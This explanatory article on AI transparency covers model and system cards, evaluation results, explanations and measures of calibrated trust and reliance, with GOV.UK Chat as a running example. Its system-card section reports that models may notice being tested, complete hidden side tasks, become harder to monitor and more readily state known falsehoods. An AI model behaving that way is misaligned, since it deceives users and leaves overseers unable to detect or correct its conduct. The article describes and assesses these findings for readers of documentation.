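# Transparency for calibrated trust in AI: documentation, evaluation results, explanations and communicated uncertainty

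## What AI transparency is for and who needs it

AI transparency means giving people the information they need to form an appropriate understanding of an AI model or system. These people, whom researchers call stakeholders, include the engineers who build a model, the organisations that put it into products, the public who use those products, the officials who oversee them, and anyone whom the outputs describe or affect. They all have to decide how much to rely on a system whose workings they mostly cannot see. Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do for the task at hand. Developers and researchers have tried to support calibrated trust with four main kinds of information: documentation of models, published test results, explanations of outputs, and statements of uncertainty.

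GOV.UK Chat illustrates how stakeholders' positions differ. This chatbot in the British government's mobile app answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services, using the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, announced the launch in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS pays to use Claude, a language model built by the American company Anthropic, to write the answers.

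Anthropic, the developer, has to decide whether a model is ready for release and which uses to permit. GDS, the deployer, has to decide whether that model gives good enough answers for the public inside its own product. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS reported 90% accuracy, up from 76% at its earliest benchmark, and cited its pilots as grounds for wider release. A new parent who asks about childcare has to decide whether to act on the answer or check it against the linked page first.

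Some of the others need information that an accuracy figure doesn't provide. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers knew, when they chose Anthropic as their supplier, that the company had (by the questioner's account) downloaded over seven million pirated books to train Claude. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) reproduces the question, which also asked about a risk assessment. Other people may never use the chatbot but have personal data on government pages. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* covers these people separately from the chatbot's users. Someone named on a page needs to know whether the chatbot can repeat their name in order to decide whether to object.

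*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, by the Microsoft researchers Liao and Vaughan (2023), offers a framework for transparency in large language models (LLMs), the kind that power chatbots. It defines transparency as enabling the relevant stakeholders to understand what a model or system can do, where it falls short, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. Disclosure alone does not meet this definition, because a company could publish hundreds of pages without helping its readers understand the system any better.

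They also distinguish functional from mechanistic understanding. Functional understanding is knowing what a system can and cannot do. A user with functional understanding of GOV.UK Chat knows that it draws only on published guidance, does not give advice, cannot see a user's own tax record and sometimes makes mistakes. Mechanistic understanding is knowing how the system produces its outputs. In GOV.UK Chat, software searches for passages close in meaning to the question, passes them to Claude with instructions, and checks the draft before showing it. Functional understanding is enough for the parent, but an engineer trying to find out why the chatbot missed the right page also needs mechanistic understanding.

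### The base model, the adapted model and the application

"The AI" in a product can refer to several things, and a fact about one may be false of another. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns from a huge body of writing to predict the next piece of text. An adapted model is a base model whose behaviour someone has changed by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on more specialised data or on people's ratings of its answers. Prompting means giving it instructions without changing the network. The application is the finished product, with its screens, search tools and filters. Different organisations often handle these stages, and those working on later stages may have no access to the model's internals.

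GDS did comparatively little to the model and a good deal around it. According to the record that DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, published in October 2025, the version then on trial used Claude Sonnet 4 with no further training by the government. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS describes the parts it added:

- a search step that picks out relevant passages of guidance
- a router that sorts greetings and requests for advice from questions the guidance can answer
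- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions to the model, which tells it to answer only from that guidance
- one guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions and another that checks the answers

Accuracy does not transfer between these levels in either direction. The 90% figure applies to questions about government services, answered with the help of the search step, so it is not a score for Claude in general. A high score for Claude on a mathematics test would likewise give the parent little reason to trust the chatbot's answers about childcare rules. GDS reports that its chatbot beats widely used consumer assistants on government questions, which suggests that the added parts can matter a lot. Habits learned on one product can also mislead users of another. The help page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) says that the tool runs on the same language model as Anthropic's own chatbot, but someone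 used to asking that chatbot for advice will find that GOV.UK Chat gives none.

Training data are different because every application inherits whatever went into its base model. It therefore made sense to ask a government the question about pirated books, even though it had not trained a model itself.

The parts can also change while the name stays the same. GOV.UK Chat originally ran on OpenAI's technology, as PublicTechnology reported in *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). On 29 September 2026, the day it launched, the US government's chatbot America.gov answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing official assessments that had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. A day later it declined to answer the same question. The Straits Times, in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026),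 could not establish whether officials had altered the settings. A new model, an edited system prompt or an extra filter could each produce this change in response, and a user cannot tell them apart.

### Four approaches and a standard for judging them

Liao and Vaughan group the existing methods into four approaches. Model reporting is documentation, such as a model card, in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limits. Publishing evaluation results means releasing scores from tests of a model or a whole application, whether run by the developer or an outside auditor. Providing explanations means describing how a system works or why it produced a particular output. The links under each GOV.UK Chat answer are a modest example, since they show which pages the answer drew on. Communicating uncertainty means indicating how likely an output is to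 be wrong, perhaps with a percentage, a highlighted word or a hedged phrase.

Their main claim is that all four kinds of transparency should be judged by whether the information helps a stakeholder reach the goal that made them want it. Someone generating a poem for fun may need hardly any information. In earlier work with colleagues, they applied this test to two common tools for interpreting models. They gave the tools to data scientists who were looking for faults in training data and in the resulting models, and found evidence that the tools could get in the way by making people overconfident about the model. A tool can therefore describe a model well and still fail the test. Stakeholders may also need information that isn't about the model, such as facts about the subject or about the organisation using the model.

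The test leaves open the hard question of whose goal counts when goals conflict. A developer protecting trade secrets and a legislator asking about training data cannot both get what they want, and no measure of usefulness will resolve that conflict.

A group's transparency needs can change with the task. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy, conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. Accuracy and privacy mattered most to all three groups when using AI tools. But 12% of users put the system's usage limits among the three most useful things to know when given a low-stakes question, compared with 44% when given a health question. Builders gave more weight to matters such as audits and training data when choosing between models than when judging an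 answer. Policymakers' choices hardly changed. Smith and colleagues suggest that this was because their scenario had them checking a chatbot's reply, much as any user would, rather than making a regulatory decision. If that is right, the decision someone faces is a better guide to what they need than their job title.

The groups differed more in how well they felt served. Among users, 28% said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. These are reports of preference and perception, so they cannot show that users would make better decisions if they had the missing information. Part of the gap is due to lower awareness among users, 32% of whom had heard of model cards, compared with 76% of builders.

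### Why language models made transparency harder

Liao and Vaughan described what models could do in August 2023, when GPT-4 was new. That description is now more dated than their reasons for expecting problems.

Earlier machine-learning models usually did one job, with well-defined inputs and outputs, so a developer could say what the model was for and measure how well it did that job. A language model accepts almost any text, and even its developer cannot fully anticipate how the model will respond. The same prompt can produce different answers, and an update can change the model's behaviour with little notice. Progress since 2023 has not made models easier to document, because a model that can do more has more to document.

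Liao and Vaughan's second reason was opacity. The models had hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers and had learned from more text than anyone could read or fully describe. No technique gave a complete picture of how a model reached an output, and some promising ones turned out to be misleading. Companies also withheld details they did have, such as the size of a model or the sources of its training data. This secrecy has since increased. Smith and colleagues cite a Stanford index that scores developers on 100 indicators of transparency, where the average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Liao and Vaughan also worried that the race to release products would displace work on transparency.

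The number of AI applications and users was also growing. People might use a single AI search engine to plan a trip, research a report or write a poem, and each use calls for a different degree of accuracy and checking. The Government Digital Service quotes figures from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults said they used AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that 64% of people who use language models at least weekly very often use them for practical tasks such as generating text or looking up facts, and 31% use them for personal and emotional support. A warning about factual errors suits the practical tasks, but it doesn't cover most of what could go wrong when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage.

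A further difficulty on their list lies with the public, who already hold beliefs about these systems, many of them wrong.

### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, built from using it and hearing about it, which they use to predict what the system will do. Liao and Vaughan take the idea from research on human-computer interaction, where a good mental model is accurate and complete, though few are both. The design researcher Donald Norman observed that people's mental models tend to be incomplete and unstable, to blur separate parts of a system together, and to favour simple rules. People can also keep a mental model despite evidence that plainly contradicts it. Because people already have a mental model when they receive new information, that information should address the model's errors instead of repeating what they know.

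*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey question about what an AI chatbot does when it responds to a prompt. Only 28% of respondents chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a human writes each reply. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so experience alone does not seem to correct these misconceptions.

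Mishra worries that people who hold the database belief may take generated text for verified fact. The belief is partly right for GOV.UK Chat, which searches a store of official pages before a language model composes the answer, though the model can introduce new errors. The survey question also tests only whether people understand the mechanism. Someone could get it wrong and still know from experience that chatbots invent references.

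Designers can try to shape users' expectations at first use. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), GDS describes three opening screens that cover what the tool is for, the need to check sources because AI makes mistakes, and what happens to conversation data. Users told GDS that the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from a government, so expectations were not always too high.

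In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people one of three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A comparison group watched no video. In the first experiment, with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The second experiment, with 604 people, replicated that result and added eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious AI system. Half of the answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, covering all four combinations of correctness and consistency.

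Participants gave the same answer as the system about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video, which explained how the models generate text, reduced agreement with answers that contradicted themselves. Its viewers agreed with 57% of those answers, compared with 62% across all participants. This gain was modest, and the test contained far more contradictions than people would normally encounter. A careful reader could also spot the contradictions from the text alone. Whether an answer was correct had no reliable effect on whether participants accepted it.

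## Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish between trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how far the system will do what the person depends on it to do. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a chatbot's answer. The people who watched Chen and colleagues' videos went along with about three quarters of the system's answers. This figure measures their reliance, but not how they felt about the system or whether relying on it was a good idea.

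Much of this vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and industrial control systems, which Lee and See (2004) reviewed in *Trust in automation*. By their definition, people who trust an agent (a machine or another person) expect it to help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Lee and See treat trust as the attitude in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability also affect what they do.

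### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. As Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, a person can trust an adviser in general and still decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong. They also describe a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

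Someone who has no time to check an answer may be in the same position as the bank customer. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students thought highly of their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it anyway. One called it "terrible at math" and said that at two in the morning it was the only option.

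Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers had only the students' own accounts of their habits. But the cases do show that how much people rely on AI can differ from how much they trust it. These students already believe that AI makes mistakes, so a warning to that effect might not change how often they use it.

### Trust in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that trust in AI is always trust that a system will keep a particular "contract", meaning a stated or implied commitment about its behaviour. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system with respect to the contract if they believe it can keep it and accept the risk that it will fail.

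Users of GOV.UK Chat might have one contract in mind about correct answers and another about the privacy of their conversations. The published accuracy figure is evidence only about the answers. Context also matters, because a model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones, although the contract looks the same in both cases.

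Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on having some way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They imagine a model that gets half of its yes-or-no decisions right, no better than tossing a coin. If an explanation shows that the model is right more often on some kinds of case than others, a user can trust it on the cases it handles well, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

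### Trust that is accurate by luck

A person can have the right amount of trust for a bad reason. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. A company with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and a good model, so the user may never be disappointed. But the user would have trusted a bad model just as much with the same interface.

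This trust is calibrated because its level matches what the system can do, but the match is a matter of luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The difference matters when the product changes, because this user will go on trusting the model if an update makes it worse but leaves the screens the same.

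Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when people understand how a model reasons and find that the reasoning fits their idea of how the task should be done, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Trust is extrinsic when it comes from the model's behaviour, such as its test results, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Test results support warranted trust only if the test cases resemble those in which the user will depend on the model.

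To find out how much of people's trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues also suggest measuring it before and after making the model better or worse. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report experiments close to this design, with reliance as the main measure. In one experiment, people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of their answers with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the person had given and felt sure about.

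Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Of these, 67% gave in to the assistant on the fifth question if it had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Among participants who weren't told the answers, 38% gave in to the assistant with the good record and 48% to the one with the bad record, a difference that could be chance. People adjusted to the assistant's trustworthiness only when they could find out whether it had been right, which chatbot users often can't do.

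A good record can also lead people into error. The 67% had sound reasons to trust the assistant, and it persuaded them to give up a correct answer.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can be badly calibrated in two directions. Lee and See call it overtrust when it exceeds the system's capabilities, and it can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of the capabilities is distrust, which can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. (Confidence calibration is something else: the match between the confidence a system states and how often it is right.)

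Resolution, another of Lee and See's terms, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions about benefits correctly, but only 50% of questions about immigration. If the two kinds of question are equally common, a user who expects 75% on benefits and 70% on immigration is right about the average. But the user's resolution is poor, because a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. This user will check too many answers about benefits and too few about immigration.

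Trust can also be more or less specific. With high functional specificity, a user trusts different parts of a system to different degrees, and might trust a chatbot's links more than its summaries. With high temporal specificity, the user's trust adjusts to changes over time or between situations, so the same user would be more careful just after the tax rules change.

To decide whether to accept a single answer, a person needs resolution at the level of answers, which means trusting right answers more than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues found some such resolution even without feedback. In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time if it argued for a wrong one. When it stated an answer without discussion, the figures were 25% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones, so the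 arguments apparently gave people a basis for judging the answers. People still did not apply the lesson to the fifth question.

Experience alone may not improve calibration. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, without telling them the true diagnoses. The gap between the ratings and the system's performance did not steadily narrow as people saw more cases.

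### Measuring appropriate reliance

The usual definition of appropriate reliance is following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often people end up agreeing with right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this count includes people who would have given the same answer without the advice. They therefore ask each person to answer first, then show the AI's advice, then ask for a final answer. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two shares from the rest:

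- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A low score on relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and a low score on relative self-reliance indicates overreliance. Someone who becomes more willing to switch answers in general will score higher on the first and lower on the second, so neither score means much alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to switch correctly more often than explanations that only highlighted features of the case. But people who saw examples were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

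Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on the last 10. The AI is therefore 80% accurate and the person 70%.

| What the person does | Correct answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Follows it in a random 80% of cases | 78 | 80% | 20% |
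| Follows it in a random 90% of cases | 79 | 90% | 10% |
| Always follows it | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Switches rightly in 18 of 20 cases and keeps a right answer in 5 of 10 | 83 | 90% | 50% |
| Always picks the right answer when either has it | 90 | 100% | 100% |

Someone who follows the AI in a random 80% of cases gets the 60 cases both got right, 16 of the 20 that only the AI got right, and 2 of the 10 that only the person got right, for a total of 78. This acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy exactly, but the person would have gotten 80 right by following the AI every time.

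Following the AI in a random 90% of cases brings the score to 79, although the person's judgement is no better than before. Extra reliance helps on average, even when the cases are chosen at random, because the AI is right more often than the person when they disagree. A researcher who looked only at the score might conclude that an explanation had improved people's judgement when it had only made them follow the AI more often.

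*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no reliable difference between the effect of explanations on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice, and they caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

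In the worked example, changing the overall level of trust cannot get the person past 80; going further takes resolution. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, using ten yes-or-no decisions, an AI that gets seven of them right, and a person who follows seven of its ten recommendations. All ten decisions will be correct if the person overrides the three wrong recommendations, but only four will be if the person overrides three right ones.

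Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without the highlighting and 69.5% with it, which is not a reliable difference.

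The 71.9% figure seems too weak to show that people without explanations were good at recognising wrong advice, as the researchers concluded. These people kept a right answer 71.9% of the time but abandoned one 28.1% of the time, nearly as often as they switched when the advice was right. A general reluctance to change their minds would produce the same numbers. With the highlighting, people switched in 38.9% of the cases where they should have and 30.5% of the cases where they shouldn't have, which hints that they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

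The method is hard to apply outside experiments, because people don't usually write down their own answer before consulting an AI. A new parent who asks a chatbot about childcare rules, for example, may not have an answer yet. Schoeffer and colleagues add that writing an answer down first may make people cling to it.

### Separating two kinds of loss

A person who scores 78 when 90 was possible might be relying on the AI too much, too little, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how much each problem lowers the score. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when the two disagree. In the worked example there are 30 disagreements, and someone who follows the AI in a random 80% of cases will follow it in about 24 of them.

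They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker, who makes the best possible use of the information available. This requires four scores:

- **The baseline** is the better of the two results from always following the AI and always following the person. Here it is 80.
- **The benchmark** is what the ideal decision-maker would score by choosing case by case. It is 90 if the available information always reveals who is right.
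- **The constrained benchmark** is the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real person does. Following it in 24 disagreements means taking all 20 of its right answers and 4 of its wrong ones, which gives 86.
- **The actual score** is 78.

The two losses are fractions of the gain that was available over the baseline:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

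discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

For this person, reliance loss is (90 − 86) ÷ 10, or 0.4, and discrimination loss is (86 − 78) ÷ 10, or 0.8, so choosing the wrong cases accounts for twice as much loss as following the AI too often. The example also shows why matching acceptance to accuracy is a poor target. With perfect information, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%, even though the AI is 80% accurate.

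Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of roughly their own ability. Explanations had made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's recommendations in the wrong cases. A warning that made people more sceptical of all its recommendations would have recovered little of that loss, but information about which kinds of question the AI tends to get wrong might have helped more.

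A low discrimination loss does not prove good judgement. Someone who always follows the AI has a discrimination loss of zero, because they never choose which recommendations to follow, and all of their shortfall counts as reliance loss.

The benchmark also depends on the information available to people. If nothing on the screen indicates when the AI is wrong, the ideal decision-maker in the example would always follow it and score 80, so doing the same would not be overreliance. The benchmark is hard to estimate for real tasks. Guo and colleagues' main analysis used an upper bound, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker learn the truth about each question. This tends to make discrimination loss look large, but they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

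### Whether trust questionnaires predict behaviour

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system instead of observing how they use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Some critics doubt that the scores predict behaviour at all.

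Some measures of trust in AI are correlated with reliance on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a scale of trust and belief were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation. The correlation was 0.43, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found a weaker link, and only for trust in the system's competence. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores changed when researchers changed a system's trustworthiness. The scores also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

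These results concern how much people rely on a system. Raees and Papangelis have stronger support for their view of how well people rely on it. In the hotel review experiment, average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 4.40 with them, although the group with explanations switched to the right answer more often. More surprisingly, in an older study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 19% for low scorers.

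The questions researchers ask may be part of the problem. Participants in Ventura and colleagues' study barely distinguished between trusting an assessment, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate, so a researcher who asks about one may get an answer about another. Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires something to be at stake. They examined a collection of seven datasets used to study explanations of language models, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for trust to be relevant.

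Using questionnaires alongside behavioural measures can still reveal differences that behaviour alone does not show. Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' study rated the assistant's deceptiveness differently depending on whether it had argued for right or wrong answers, but its record made no reliable difference to how often they gave in.

### What counts as appropriate

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) observes that researchers do not agree on what makes reliance appropriate. Under the common definition, each decision is judged by its outcome. By that standard, someone who follows a system that is right 99% of the time relies on it inappropriately whenever it is wrong, even if nobody could have foreseen the error. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate, the person or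 the AI. But for tasks with detectable errors, they define reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either alone, which rules out always following the AI, however accurate it is.

Most of these measures also treat all errors alike. In the worked example, always following the AI gains 20 right answers and loses 10 compared with ignoring it. If each lost answer meant a missed tax deadline and a fine, while each gained answer saved only a little inconvenience, the person might be better off ignoring the AI. The two choices break even when the harm from a lost answer is twice the benefit of a gained one. Guo and colleagues' method can account for this because it scores decisions by their payoffs, so researchers can penalize some errors more heavily.

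Checking also takes time and effort, which their method leaves out unless researchers include them in the payoffs. Suppose the person could settle each of the 30 disagreements by looking up the answer. That would raise the score from 80 to 90, but each extra right answer would take three checks. That effort is worthwhile when the question is whether a family qualifies for free childcare, but not in a pub quiz. Accepting some wrong answers can therefore be sensible, and a study that counts every such answer as overreliance will overstate the problem.

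When someone relies on an AI to save time, its errors may harm someone else. A caseworker who accepts an AI's assessment of a benefits claim without checking it saves a few minutes, but if the assessment is wrong, the claimant may lose a month's income. This reliance may be appropriate given what the caseworker could lose, but inappropriate given what the claimant could lose.

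## Model cards, system cards and other documentation

A benefits office choosing an AI system to assess claims needs to know which kinds of claim the system tends to get wrong. The developer usually has the best evidence about this because it tested the system before release, and it passes that evidence on through documentation.

### The original model card

Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that developers publish a model card, a page or two in a standard format, with each trained model. The card has nine fields, which can inform different decisions.

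| Field | What the developer writes | A decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and under what licence | Whether the card describes the version on offer |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Whether to consider the model at all |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Which conditions to try out before launch |
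| Metrics | The measures of performance, and any threshold for turning a score into a verdict | Where to set the threshold |
| Evaluation data | The test cases and the reasons for choosing them | Whether the results are likely to hold for the buyer's own cases |
| Training data | What the model learned from, as far as the developer can share it | Whether to expect gaps in its knowledge, or legal trouble |
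| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group, and for combinations of groups | Whether some people would get a worse service |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | Which protections to add |
| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested, and advice on use | Which further tests to run |

Mitchell and colleagues particularly wanted developers to report results separately for different groups. In one of their examples, a model that detects smiles in photographs was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups as smiling. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this. The fields of a model card also depend on each other, because a result for older men means little to a reader who doesn't know how many of them were in the test data.

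### From model cards to system cards

This format suits a model with a single use. Language models have many uses, and people usually access them through a larger application, so many developers publish system cards, which describe a model together with the instructions and filters around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Meta, which argued that risk arises from the whole system, not just the model.

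Documents with the same name can differ in content and purpose. Meta wrote its 22 system cards to help ordinary users understand how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for long technical reports on new models. Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft's nearest equivalents are its Transparency Notes. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat warn that the lack of a common format makes products hard to compare. They consider the section on limitations perhaps the most useful to adopters, because an organisation that knows a system's weak points can add a filter or have a person check the output.

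Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers two products that use the same trained network with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity that Mythos allows for approved customers. A test result for one may not hold for the other, so Anthropic states which one it tested each time. It also found that the safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A deployer that writes its own system prompt, as GDS does for GOV.UK Chat, would have to repeat such tests on its own product.

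The card is more than 200 pages long. About 50 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Another 40 cover its capabilities, and 27 cover its possible welfare. Anthropic describes the training data in one paragraph, as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. A legislator could not learn from this description whether the model was trained on pirated books. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item about the previous version, lists that version's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

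Anthropic is more forthcoming about the model's weaknesses. When answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than its predecessor, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Someone used to the older model may need to check the new one's answers more often. Mythos 5.1 also complies more readily than recent Claude models with instructions to state things it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be small. Anthropic tested whether the model could run an influence campaign but calls the test inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

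In the system card released at about the same time as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what can be learned from the alignment tests about its behaviour elsewhere. It also reports that Astra's monitorability, roughly how easily overseers can detect misbehaviour, is lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a shorter safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Fewer flags are less reassuring if misbehaviour has become harder to detect. Anthropic likewise took Mythos 5.1's skill at completing hidden side tasks as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. A buyer cannot tell from either company's statement whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 is harder to monitor.

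Model and system cards are generally difficult to compare. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 of them. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. Anthropic's were the longest on average, and OpenAI's longest was for Astra. Some developers reported dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Even when two companies used the same test, they often ran it under different conditions. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. This makes the material readable but leaves little room for the test conditions that determine whether two scores are comparable.

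Reading one document may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards, so a newcomer has to find those as well. Developers also correct cards after publishing them. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk in the summary of its Mythos 5 card from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document. Anyone who had read only the original summary would have thought Anthropic rated the risk higher than it did.

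A reader may also not be able to tell how the developer got from the results to its decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for the models Anthropic released in November. The biology results were somewhat higher than before, and Anthropic judged that they did not reach its next risk threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. Without knowing this, outsiders can follow the scores from one release to the next but can't tell how close the model is to needing stronger protections.

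### A model card used for a decision

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Platforms have long used hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. This misses new images, so platforms also need classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image is abusive. OpenAI offers its classifier free to approved organisations, which must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The center also helped OpenAI build the tool.

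A platform considering the classifier has to decide whether to use it, what score an image must reach to be flagged, and how many people it needs to review the flags. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier. It is organised much like the 2019 proposal, with sections on data, intended uses, results by demographic group and known limitations. Another section covers tests by early partners. The 2019 format works here because the classifier has only one task.

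Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that the card gives platforms the information they need, for the first time, to use such a classifier as effectively as possible. They expect it to help platforms choose thresholds and decide when a person should review an image. It can also show developers and research funders where the largest gaps are. Makers of competing classifiers have not published cards, so a platform can't find out whether their products do better.

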